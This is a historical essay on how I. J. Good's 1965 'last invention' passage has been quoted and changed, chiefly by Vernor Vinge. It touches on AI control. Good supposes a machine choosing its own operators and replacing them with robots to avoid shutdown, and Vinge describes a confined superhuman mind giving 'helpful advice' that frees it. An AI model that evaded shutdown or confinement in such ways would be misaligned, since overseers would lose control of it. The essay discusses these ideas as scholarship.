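# How I. J. Good's "Last Invention" Passage Has Been Quoted, 1965 to 2026

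## Good's 1965 paper and its most quoted paragraph

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 58-page paper that is mostly about how the brain stores meanings and retrieves memories. Writers on artificial intelligence have for decades quoted one five-sentence paragraph from it, often with some of the sentences missing. The paragraph is about a machine cleverer than any human. Good reasoned that it could design machines better than itself, leading to an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never again need to invent anything, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

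Irving John Good (1916–2009), known as Jack, spent most of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Good's curriculum vitae (2004) lists him as the main statistician there under Alan Turing and then under two other chiefs. He later lectured at Manchester and worked for eleven years at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. When the 1965 paper appeared, he held a research fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Berkshire. In the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography entry *Good, Irving John*, Cox (2013) remarks on Good's broad interests and "aphoristic style". Stanley Kubrick consulted him while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* (2009).

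### How Good laid out the paper

Good's paper fills pages 31 to 88 of volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, which Franz Alt and Morris Rubinoff edited for Academic Press. The paper grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he was still making small changes in May 1964. The contents list gives each section's starting page, which is enough to work out the sections' approximate lengths.

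| Section | Starts on page | Length in pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 31 | 2 |
| 2. Ultraintelligent machines and their value | 33 | 4 |
| 3. Communication as regeneration | 37 | 3 |
| 4. Representations of "meaning" | 40 | 3 |
| 5. Recall and information retrieval | 43 | 11 |
| 6. Cell assemblies and subassemblies | 54 | 20 |
| 7. An assembly theory of meaning | 74 | 3 |
| 8. The economy of meaning | 77 | 1 |
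| 9. Conclusions | 78 | 2 |
| 10. Appendix on informational and causal interactions | 80 | 3 |
| 11. References | 83 | 6 |

Sections 3 to 8 run from page 37 to page 78, about 41 of the 52 pages before the reference list. Nearly everything Good says about how the machine would affect the world is in the four pages of section 2.

The 41-page paper contains a theory of the brain. Good argues that a listener who hears a blurred sound replaces it with the word it probably stands for, and so has less to remember. He calls this "regeneration". Meaning reduces what must be remembered even further, he argues, because people remember what a sentence meant and forget its wording. He estimates that if every proposition had a hundred possible wordings, a brain that linked meanings instead of wordings would need 10,000 times fewer links. He compares recalling a memory to finding a document by its index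 terms, and works out the probabilities with Bayes' theorem. For the physical mechanism, he borrows the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that fires as a unit for about half a second and often stands for a word. Good adds "subassemblies", smaller groups that stay active for some seconds after the assembly breaks up and help determine which assembly fires next.

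### The passage, part by part

The passage opens Section 2 of Good's paper, on page 33. The table splits it into ten parts, in Good's order, so that readers can check later quotations against the original.

| Sentence | Part | Good's words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definition | "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" |
| 2 | Design premise | "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities" |
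| 2 | Better machines | "could design even better machines" |
| 2 | Explosion | "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" |
| 2 | People overtaken | "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" |
| 2 | Citations | a bracket with the reference numbers 22, 34 and 44 |
| 3 | Last-invention clause | "the last invention that man need ever make" |
| 3 | Docility clause | "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" |
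| 4 | First science-fiction sentence | "made so seldom outside of science fiction" |
| 5 | Second science-fiction sentence | "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" |

Good's definition requires an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass even the best person in every intellectual activity. A machine that beat everyone at chess or at proving theorems would not qualify if some person could still outdo it at something else that takes thought. The definition does not specify how the machine works, what its goals are or whether it is conscious.

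The second sentence contains the whole argument for an explosion. People will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine. By definition it far surpasses them at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine than they did. An explosion requires this step to repeat, with each better machine designing a better one again. Good doesn't state the repetition here, but he does in the introduction: "Later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines." He also moves from saying the machine "could" design better ones to saying there "unquestionably" would be an explosion, although a machine able to design its successor might for some reason not do it. He takes up that possibility in the next paragraph of the paper. "Unquestionably" is a strong word for Good, whose claims elsewhere in section 2 tend to be "fairly probable" or "very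 possible".

The bracket of reference numbers closes the second sentence. All three lead to earlier writings by Good himself.

The third sentence begins with "Thus", so Good offers it as a consequence of the explosion. In the last-invention clause, he claims that people would no longer need to invent things once the machine arrived, though they still could, because something far better at inventing would be available. The docility clause, which begins "provided that", makes this conditional on the machine being docile enough to *tell* people how to keep it under control, so people would have to get the method of control from the machine itself. Good does not explain how to make a machine that docile or what would happen if it were not, and he does not return to docility anywhere in the paper.

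In the fourth sentence, Good finds it curious that "this point" comes up so rarely outside science fiction. It is not quite clear which point he means. The nearest candidate is the whole third sentence, including its condition, but he could equally mean the explosion or the general idea of machines that outstrip their makers. He names no author or story. The fifth sentence is a short aphorism defending science fiction, and it leads into the next paragraph, which begins with a science-fiction plot.

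### The opening page

Two pages before the passage, the paper opens with a one-sentence paragraph: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good does not argue for this claim there, name the danger the machine would avert, or explain why it has to be built early. He comes closest to giving a reason in section 2, where he tries to put a price on the machine.

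Virginia Tech, where Good worked from 1967, issued a three-page reprint as a technical report in 2005. The abstract in the university's record of Good's paper consists of the survival sentence and the paragraph that follows it. It includes none of the five sentences of the "last invention" passage.

The next paragraph of Good's paper explains why a paper about a future machine contains so much neurology. Good writes that people need to understand more about the brain, thought, or both to design the machine. He believes that the first ultraintelligent machine will most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that the subassembly theory will partly explain its behaviour. He limits this prediction to the first machine. He asks of the later ones, which other machines will design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

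Later in section 2, Good argues for neural circuitry by comparing computers with the brain. He puts the human cortex at about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses. He expects large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, which he thinks could make them a million times faster than the brain. But the brain does an enormous number of things at once, and he judges it "fairly probable" that a computer's speed will not make up for this. The machine would then have to be "ultraparallel", with a very large number of parts working at the same time. He thinks it "just possible" that a machine with dependable parts could manage with far fewer of them, since neurons are unreliable and the brain presumably uses much of its capacity for backup. For the rest of the paper, he assumes an artificial neural network.

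Some of the engineering is dated. Good suggests joining the artificial neurons by tiny short-range radios, so that two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency. Closer tuning would make the connection stronger, and learning would improve the tuning. The machine would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and its instruction would "resemble that of a child". Good thinks a baby's first familiarity with objects and sounds is more remarkable than anything the child learns later, and infers that most of the difficulty will be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape. He also supposes that money can substitute for ingenuity. A well-designed machine of a billion components might be taught to become ultraintelligent, and so might a much more carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many.

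### The rest of section 2

In the two-sentence paragraph after the passage, Good mentions a science-fiction story, which he does not identify, about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that this would not be an "insuperable difficulty", even if machines can be egotistical, because the machine could add new equipment to itself and gradually improve "out of all recognition". On this answer, the explosion could come from a single machine that kept upgrading itself, which would have no successor to take its job. It would not require a series of separate machines, each replacing the one before.

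Good next answers B. V. Bowden, a British scientist who had written about computers. Bowden said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good had heard a speaker make much the same point at an engineering meeting, and he takes the two cases to show that very intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agrees that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be a waste of money. But he thinks it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Bowden's comparison would then no longer apply, since nobody can make an ultraintelligent human brain by the usual method at any price. Good words the factor of two as a guess and gives no calculation for it.

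He then asks what the machine would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated the value to the world of John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good uses this as a unit and suggests that "it might not be extravagant" to value an ultraintelligent machine at a megakeynes, a million times as much, or 10¹⁷ pounds. His reason, which is as close as the paper comes to defending the survival sentence, is that the machine will give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". But in the same sentence he says that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, and he goes on to mention the "opposite possibility", that the human race becomes redundant.

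Good estimates that simulating all the neurons of a whole man, at ten dollars each, would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He doubts that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes, or 100 million pounds, which was then about 280 million dollars and less than a three-hundredth of his estimate. Even a tiny chance of success would justify spending that much, though, because a millikeynes staked on a prize of a megakeynes breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

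In the same paragraph on value, Good asks whether a machine could feel pain, especially one with chemical artificial neurons, and whether an ultraintelligent machine should be dismantled by its owners when it becomes obsolete. He expects the machines to create social problems but thinks they might also solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men". He writes that people will fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them. He knows his remarks may sound fanciful, but to him they seem "very real and urgent", and he asks for attention to them "outside of science fiction", a phrase he had used in the "last invention" passage.

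The rest of section 2 covers the years before the machine exists. Good expects the best intellectual work of that period to come from people and computers working closely together, with the computer providing speed and accuracy and the person providing imagination. His example is chess, and he proposes shuffling the pieces on the back rank so that a program cannot win with a stored opening trap. He thinks that by about 1980 the results of such partnerships will encourage large grants for further development.

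### The dated forecast

Good returns to the machine's arrival only in section 9, which starts on page 78. He puts "conclusions" in quotation marks and warns that they are primarily his opinions, "as they must be" in a paper on this subject at that date. The first is that it is "more probable than not" that people will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it will be the last invention they need to make, because it will lead to an intelligence explosion.

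Good's views on probability are a reason to take his phrase "more probable than not" literally. Cox writes that a single conviction runs through Good's work, that clear reasoning about important questions requires probability, and Good was an early advocate of treating probabilities as degrees of belief. Read literally, the forecast gives a chance above one half over about thirty-six years from the last changes to the text. His wording seems to apply that estimate to two claims jointly, that the machine will exist by the end of the century and that people will need no further inventions after it.

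The forecast, in the paper's conclusions, is also Good's second version of the last-invention clause. The first, on page 33, has the condition that the machine be docile enough. In the second, Good omits this condition and ends the sentence with a reason, the intelligence explosion.

The next sentence is "This will transform society in an unimaginable way." Good does not describe the transformation and turns to the hardware. He predicts an ultraparallel machine, probably with a very large artificial neural network, whose parts might communicate by miniature radio. It would directly control a multimillion-dollar computer and an information-retrieval system. He expects it to be good at language and to work with the meanings of propositions, because that is economical, as it is for people. His remaining conclusions concern subassemblies, the estimation of probabilities, the possible function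 of sleep and the rate at which artificial synapses should change. Good hopes that the discussion of subassemblies will have contributed to psychology even if the first such machine turns out not to contain a vast neural network.

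## Good's earlier statements and the citations the quotation drops

Good had published the argument of the "last invention" passage six years before the 1965 paper. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he described a machine that designs a better machine, predicted an "explosion", and considered its effects on people. The text comes from a lecture he gave to IBM researchers at Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. IBM printed it the following June. Good cites it and two of his other writings in bracketed reference numbers at the end of the passage's second sentence. Writers who quote the passage commonly omit these numbers.

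### The IBM lecture

Like the 1965 paper, the lecture is mostly about other subjects. About sixteen of its seventeen pages concern the brain and the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to sort shapes into classes. Good was not very impressed with the results so far. He had heard that Rosenblatt thought his own latest mathematics was wrong, and there was only "a rumour" that a perceptron could tell squares from circles. He put first among Rosenblatt's contributions the choice of a good name and the publicity it attracted, which had helped bring in a $100,000 grant. But he thought the research was worth doing, partly because engineers might be able to copy the brain's structure without understanding it, and so build an intelligent machine before anyone could say exactly what intelligence is.

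The lecture also contains a definition of learning that comes close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, though Good did not connect the two. He defined an organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it as learning if it uses experience to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying is also a procedure, which he called "type II", and the organisation can learn to improve that too, "and so on". Good used this to guess at what the layers of the cortex do. On the next page he supposed that an automaton able to detect improvements in how it classifies things could reward itself for them, and so improve without producing any outward response.

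Near the end, Good asked how much money should be spent on artificial brains, which meant guessing the chances of success. He guessed that "a really useful" one would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives about 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1988. He attached no probability to this range. It applied only if somebody built such a brain within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on".

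Good thought the main argument against success was the number of neurons in the human cortex, with almost as many in a chimpanzee's. In favour of success, he expected that within ten years electronic parts would be small, cheap and perhaps a million times faster than neurons. He also argued that evolution had been wasteful and blind, whereas engineers could select intelligently. He admitted that someone might argue it would be easier to make life from chemicals than to make a brain. He answered that computer programs had already had some limited success at simulating intelligence, and that people can use introspection to examine their conscious thoughts but not their biochemistry.

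Good describes the explosion in one paragraph on page 17. Engineers design a machine that is "good enough" and put it to work designing a better one. The first machine might cost, say, $100 million, a thousand times Rosenblatt's grant. At this point, Good wrote, an explosion "will clearly occur". People will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and will no longer need to work. The outcome could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem. He thought the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

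He then considered how fast this would happen, and thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". He did not define critical size, but in context it seems to be the size at which a machine can design a better one. If he was right, people would have "no very good machine" and then, after a very short transition, "a great many exceedingly good ones". He therefore considered it "especially important" to simulate intelligence on ordinary general-purpose computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He didn't explain why. Presumably a program can be useful while it is still fairly stupid, so people would get used to moderately intelligent machines before the exceedingly good ones arrived. On that reading, the transition would be longer because it would start sooner, without anyone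 having to slow development.

The critical size also affects how to read the 20-year guess. If a brain becomes really useful only when it can nearly design its successor, then a guess about the first useful brain is almost a guess about the explosion. But the 20-year guess was conditional, and Good's only unconditional forecast in 1958 was a better-than-even chance by 2058. In the 1965 paper, he gave the same odds for 2000.

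### What Good changed by 1965

Good changed nearly all of the argument between the lecture and the passage, but he kept its central step, in which a machine designs a better machine.

| Part of the argument | 1958 lecture | 1965 passage |
|---|---|---|
| First machine | "good enough" to design a better one | far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity |
| Its price | about $100 million | not given |
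| What follows | "explosion" | "intelligence explosion" |
| Good's confidence | "clearly" | "unquestionably" |
| What people can give up | work | inventing |
| Possible outcomes | Utopia or extermination | human intelligence "left far behind" |
| Control | people give machines the aim of serving them | the machine tells people how to control it |
| Length of the transition | probably very short | not discussed |
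| Science fiction | not mentioned | the last two sentences |

The definition makes the later version a better argument. In the lecture, Good started by assuming a machine good enough to design a better one. In 1965 he derived that ability from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. However, the definition is stricter than an explosion requires. A machine that was very good at designing machines but bad at everything else could set off the explosion Good described in 1958, but it would not be ultraintelligent.

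The change in the condition about control seems more important. In 1958 Good said the builders had to give the machines the right aim. In 1965 he asked only that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. The two conditions may be nearly equivalent, since a machine that aimed to serve people would presumably tell them what they needed to know. But docility, as he worded it, is something people hope to find in the machine, and he no longer told anyone to build it in.

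Good also dropped the word "extermination." The closest he came to it in section 2 of the 1965 paper was his remark, on the page after the passage, that the human race might become redundant. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival requires an ultraintelligent machine. In the lecture, he had presented the machine as likely and possibly deadly, but had not claimed that people needed it to survive.

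In 1965, Good kept part of his earlier idea of a critical size. He guessed that doubling the cost would turn a machine of ordinary ability into an ultraintelligent one, which also implies a short step between the two. But he no longer concluded that people should try to lengthen the transition. When he discussed the years before the ultraintelligent machine, he valued the joint work of people and computers for its results and for the grants it might attract.

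### The works behind the three numbers

Good introduced the numbers in the bracket with the words "see for example", and they refer to entries in the paper's printed reference list. The publisher's online list is numbered differently, so anyone who looks up the three numbers there will find three other works by Good that also seem plausible. The printed list has four entries with letters, 16a, 78a, 80a and 83a, which were presumably late additions. The online list gives each of these a whole number, which moves all the entries after it down by one. The last entry, by Zangwill, is therefore 108 in print and 112 online.

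| Number | Work Good meant | Work at that number online |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Review of a book by D. R. Hartree (1951) | *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) |
| 34 | *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) | *Could a Machine Make Probability Judgments?* (1959) |
| 44 | *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) | *The Mind-Body Problem, or Could an Android Feel Pain?* (1962) |

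Good's other citations confirm the printed numbering. He cites 43 where he asks whether a machine could feel pain, which fits the android essay. He cites 34 beside a conjecture that neurons gain inhibitory connections, one per generation, as the brain grows by cell division. The IBM lecture contains a version of that conjecture.

The earliest of the three works is Good's (1951) book review, *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*. In it, he wrote that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could do its own programming". This anticipates part of his later argument, since a machine that writes its own programs is redesigning part of itself, but Good does not describe a succession of ever better machines or an intelligence explosion here.

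The 1962 chapter appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection that Good edited with two colleagues. The filmmaker James Barrat calls it "kind of a warm-up" and quotes a few lines in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. In those lines, Good supposes that intelligent machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and says they would need to do so to make up for "the problems created by their own existence". The end of disease would bring overpopulation, and efficient "low-grade robots", designed by the main machines, would bring unemployment. The 1965 paper omits these examples and says only that the machines will create social problems and might solve them. The chapter's mention of unemployment is also less cheerful than the lecture's prediction that people would no longer have to work.

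### How 1965 came to look like the beginning

The bracket shows that Good is restating something. He placed it after the sentence containing "unquestionably", where a reader might well want more support. The IBM lecture offers little, because Good asserts the explosion there as briefly as he does in the passage. Cutting the bracket mainly hides the idea's history, since a reader of the shortened quotation has no sign that the idea is older than 1965.

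For example, History of Information's 1965 entry, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, credits the paper with originating the concept and quotes the passage without the bracket. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that "very few" people saw the prospect in the 1950s. He gave John von Neumann as an example and placed Good in the 1960s. Good was also one of those who saw it in the 1950s, though Vinge may well have been right that there were very few. The phrase "intelligence explosion" is a better reason for choosing 1965, since the lecture has only "explosion".

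Barrat knew the 1962 chapter but still dated the idea too late. He writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960 and that the intelligence explosion "was born" with the talks two years later. Good had discussed both the perceptron and the explosion in a lecture at IBM in 1958. Barrat also suggests what might have been on Good's mind as he arrived at the idea, including the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy. But the lecture came almost four years before the missile crisis, and Good had finished the first draft of the 1965 paper by April 1963, seven months before Kennedy's death. Both events could have influenced his revisions, and the missile crisis could have influenced the survival sentence, but neither can explain where the explosion argument came from.

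Luke Muehlhauser, posting on LessWrong as lukeprog (2012), restored credit to the lecture in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of the first appearances of ideas about catastrophic risk from AI, up to 1993. He dated two of these ideas to Good's 1959 report: the intelligence explosion, and the need to give superintelligent machines goals that are friendly to people. The 1965 paper has no separate entry, but Muehlhauser mentions it under 1959 as the place where Good later called the idea an "intelligence explosion".

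Muehlhauser also includes precursors from before 1959. He quotes lectures from 1949 in which von Neumann described a "critical size" for automata that build other automata. Below that size, each automaton can build only simpler ones, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. Both terms also appear in Good's lecture, though that is not enough to show that he took them from von Neumann. Muehlhauser judged that von Neumann "came very close" to the intelligence explosion. Von Neumann was describing how complex a machine must be to build a more complex one, while Good was describing a machine intelligent enough to design a more intelligent one. The timeline also includes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", though in the lines Muehlhauser quotes, Turing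 does not say that machines would design their successors.

The 1965 "last invention" passage doesn't mention the machine's motivation, but Good raised the subject both before and after it. In the earlier lecture, he spoke of giving machines an aim. In a 1970 paper, he considered the proposal that people should simply be ready to switch off an ultraintelligent machine. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation".

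One commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that working out who had each idea first was worth Muehlhauser's time. Muehlhauser answered that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people judge how often different thinkers reach such conclusions independently. His own quotation from Good's lecture is shortened, though. An ellipsis replaces Good's mention of the hundred million dollars, and the extract stops just before Good mentions the critical size, so it omits his proposal for giving people more time to adapt.

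## Vinge's quotation of 1993

Few people seem to have quoted the "last invention" passage in the 28 years after Good published it. The first prominent quotation is in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge quoted the first three sentences of the passage, followed by a forecast Good made 45 pages later. He allowed anyone to copy the paper, and several websites have done so, so his selection reached many people who had never seen Good's original.

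### Between 1965 and 1993

Good kept writing about intelligent machines in these years, with little effect. In the 1970 paper where he considered switching off an ultraintelligent machine, he also guessed that one would arrive in about 1993 or 1994 and proposed an association to discuss the consequences. For about forty years, hardly anyone seems to have cited that paper for his views on superintelligent machines.

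Good touched on the subject again in a 1977 paper about probability and computer chess, which the University of Minnesota Press reprinted in 1983. He wrote that he had believed, and still did, that a machine would "ultimately be able to simulate all intellectual activities of any man", a remark the mathematician Doron Zeilberger singled out in *A Eulogy for Jack Good* (2009). The wording is close to Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but the claim is much weaker. This machine only has to simulate human intellectual activities, whereas the ultraintelligent machine had to far surpass them, and Good gives no date beyond "ultimately".

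General readers could also find a similar idea in other people's words. *The Mind of the Machine*, a popular essay of the period, quotes Marvin Minsky, the MIT artificial intelligence researcher, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become "nearly as intelligent as we are and then stop" and doubted that people would always be able to compete with them. In the quoted lines, Minsky does not explain how machines would surpass human intelligence, whereas Good said they would do so by designing their successors.

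In his own short history of the period, Vinge wrote that "recognition of the cataclysm spread" through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and cited four works. Two were his own: a 1966 story about a chimpanzee with human intelligence, and a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which he describes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The others were Hannes Alfvén's *The End of Man?* and Greg Bear's *Blood Music*. Three of the four are fiction, and Vinge does not say that any of them drew on Good. That omission is only weak evidence that nobody was quoting the passage. Many magazines, fanzines and robotics books of those years are hard to search, and they may well contain quotations that nobody has noticed.

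### What Vinge kept and what he left out

A volunteer group at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland organised the symposium. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), it was meant to encourage thinking about the technologies needed to explore space over the next thousand years. Vinge, one of four keynote speakers, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected the human era to end soon afterwards.

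Vinge quoted Good as a forerunner. He had just quoted John von Neumann, as the mathematician Stan Ulam remembered him, on technology approaching "some essential singularity". Vinge thought von Neumann probably still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered the essential thing to be superhuman intelligence, which Good's passage described. Vinge had already made a similar argument himself, that a greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences at shorter and shorter intervals.

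| Part of Good's paper | Page | In Vinge's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Survival sentence | 31 | left out |
| Definition and explosion | 33 | kept |
| Citations of Good's three earlier works | 33 | cut, with nothing to mark the gap |
| Last-invention clause | 33 | kept |
| Docility clause | 33 | kept |
| Science-fiction sentences | 33 | cut, at the ellipsis |
| Dated forecast | 78 | kept, without its final clause |
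| "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'" | 78 | cut, with nothing to mark the gap |
| "This will transform society in an unimaginable way" | 78 | left out |

The ellipsis replaces everything between page 33 and page 78. It has its own line in Vinge's online text, so readers can see that they are looking at two extracts. Vinge made two other cuts without marking them. He removed the reference numbers from the second sentence, and he put a full stop after "need make", where Good had gone on to give his reason.

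Omitting the reason does little harm because the first extract already contains the intelligence explosion. Putting the two extracts together matters more, because Vinge's readers see the last-invention claim twice within a few lines, first with the docility condition and then, at the end of the quotation, without it. They might assume that the condition still applies or read the second statement as an unconditional prediction. Good's text doesn't settle which reading is right, but it separates the two statements by 45 pages.

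The forecast also gave the argument a date, which the passage alone does not have. By March 1993, less than eight years remained for Good's machine to be built on time. Vinge would have been surprised to see such a machine before 2005, so he must have expected Good's forecast to be wrong, although he did not say so. He did mention Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He gave calendar years for his own prediction to avoid what he called "relative-time ambiguity".

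It is odd that Vinge, a science-fiction writer, cut the science-fiction sentences. In the paragraph after his comment on Good, he suggested that science-fiction writers "felt the first concrete impact" of the idea, because they could no longer imagine a believable far future. Good's remark that people seldom made the point outside science fiction would have led into this. Perhaps Vinge thought the remark would not help him with an audience of engineers. In the outline of his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he did list Good's paper with a work of fiction, Alfvén's book, under the question of what happens if AI research succeeds.

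Good opened his paper by claiming that people needed an ultraintelligent machine in order to survive. Vinge did not quote that sentence. It was never part of the "last invention" passage, but Vinge also quoted from the paper's conclusions, so he was not confining himself to the passage. His own paper was subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era" and listed human extinction among the possible results of superhuman intelligence, but it does not tell readers that he and Good differed on this.

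### Vinge's comment on Good

Directly after the quotation, Vinge wrote that Good "captured the essence of the runaway" but "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". This is mostly right about the 1965 paper. Good gave only a few words each to the chance that the machine's value would be negative and the chance that the human race would become redundant before moving on.

Still, Vinge stopped quoting one sentence too early. In the next sentence of his conclusions, Good says that the machine will transform society "in an unimaginable way", which is close to Vinge's own idea of a singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded". Vinge's comment is also less fair to Good's work as a whole. In two works that Vinge did not cite, Good had mentioned the extermination of the human race (in his 1958 lecture) and considered how a machine might avoid being switched off (in 1970).

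In his next sentence, Vinge denies that a machine of the kind Good describes would be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The word "tool" does not appear in section 2 of Good's paper, though Vinge's quotation marks could suggest that it was Good's. Good treated the machine partly as property, but he also wanted it to use language well so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor. In his introduction he called it a "deus ex machina" that people would probably build in their own image.

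The denial bears most directly on the docility clause, quoted a few lines earlier. If a far more intelligent being would never serve a less intelligent one, the machine would not be docile and Good's condition would not be met. The comparison with animals does not establish this, because a machine's builders would have at least some influence over its aims, whereas rabbits did not design people or choose what people want. It is difficult to say whether that influence would be enough to make the machine docile, and Vinge addressed the question only later in the paper.

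There he discussed Eric Drexler, who had argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could use superhuman machines safely by surrounding them with rules or physical barriers and examining what they produced. Vinge remarked, "This is I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, with a dose of caution." Both proposals were meant to let people benefit from the machine's intelligence while staying in charge. Drexler planned for people to set up the controls themselves. Good hoped the machine would tell people how to control it, but he stated this only as a condition and had no plan for meeting it. "A dose of caution" therefore seems a reasonable description of the difference.

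Vinge thought that neither kind of barrier would work. To argue against physical confinement, he asked readers to imagine being locked in their houses by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally free them. Vinge did not connect this objection to Good, but it is even stronger against Good than against Drexler, because Good's condition requires people to take the machine's advice about control.

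Vinge argued against built-in rules because any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would then favour more dangerous machines without them. This argument would apply even if one builder managed to make a perfectly docile machine, because another could gain an advantage by making one that was not docile. In section 2, Good did not consider what rival builders might do.

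Vinge probably did not have the rest of section 2 clearly in mind in 1993. In the same paper, he suggested developing teams of humans and computers for chess tournaments, but did not mention that Good had discussed chess players working with machines on the pages just after the passage. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had said in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". Good borrowed the phrase and thought that a chess player could already use a computer this way "quite effectively". Vinge noticed the overlap ten years later, while preparing notes for a reprint. "I took a close look at this paper," wrote Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, and he found Good's paper "even more insightful" than the quotation. He singled out the chess teams and Good's proposal to shuffle the starting positions, which the chess champion Garry Kasparov had also discussed. He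 did not change his own comment about disturbing consequences.

### The slip "any any man"

Vinge's online text contains a typing error. Good's definition has "of any man however clever", but Vinge's copy has "of any any man". The first "any" ends a line and the second begins the next, where typists easily repeat a word. NASA's printed proceedings have the same error at the same line break, so it was probably already in the text Vinge submitted. The error is not in Good's 1965 text, so it can help show which later copies come from Vinge.

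Four republications of the whole paper keep the error. The one on The Decoder, a news site about AI, has the original title. The other three have different titles: *What is the Singularity?* on a website of Ray Kurzweil's writings, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* on a website about magnetic resonance imaging, and *The Singularity* in the online library of the arts group FoAM.

The correct wording appears in three other copies: the 2013 reprint, a version hosted at Carnegie Mellon University (Vinge 1993, *Technological Singularity*), and another online copy with that title. All three also differ slightly from the symposium paper elsewhere. For example, the passage introducing Good has "The 1960s saw recognition" instead of "In the 1960s there was recognition". The error therefore seems to have disappeared when Vinge or an editor revised the paper. *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly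 changed version in its Winter 1993 issue, which may be the source of the corrected text.

| Copy | "any any man" | Number of the reference to Good |
|---|---|---|
| NASA proceedings | yes | 10 |
| Vinge's own web page | yes | 10 |
| The Decoder's copy | yes | 10 |
| *What is the Singularity?* | yes | 11 |
| *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* | yes | 11 |
| *The Singularity* | yes | 11 |
| Carnegie Mellon copy | no | 2 |
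| Other copy of *Technological Singularity* | no | none |
| 2013 reprint | no | 1 |

The six copies with the error also differ in their reference numbers. Three cite Good's paper as number 10 and three cite it as number 11. Other references are also one higher in the second group, so at some point somebody added or removed a work that comes before Good in the alphabet. It may have been a story by Isaac Asimov, since Vinge mentions his laws of robotics and the 2013 reprint includes his "Runaround" in its further reading. Either way, the copies on the web do not all come from the page on Vinge's own site.

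The error in a copy is good evidence that the text came from Vinge, since two people are unlikely to double the same word independently. Correct wording reveals very little about the source, because a writer could have taken it from Good's printed paper, from Vinge's revised text, or from the faulty text after noticing an obvious mistake. Another possible source is Robert J. Bradbury's web transcription of Good's whole paper, made in September 1999, in which the definition is correct. The extract on Gizmodo from Barrat's book also has the correct wording, which is not enough to show whether Barrat copied it from Good or from somebody else.

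This method has a more serious limit. All six copies with the error reproduce Vinge's entire paper, so they do not show that anyone took the quotation out of it and used it separately. The way Vinge joined the two extracts would be a better sign of that, because somebody working from Good's paper would have little reason to put the forecast straight after the docility clause and end it at exactly "need make". The combination also remains when someone corrects the typing error, as it did in the revised text.

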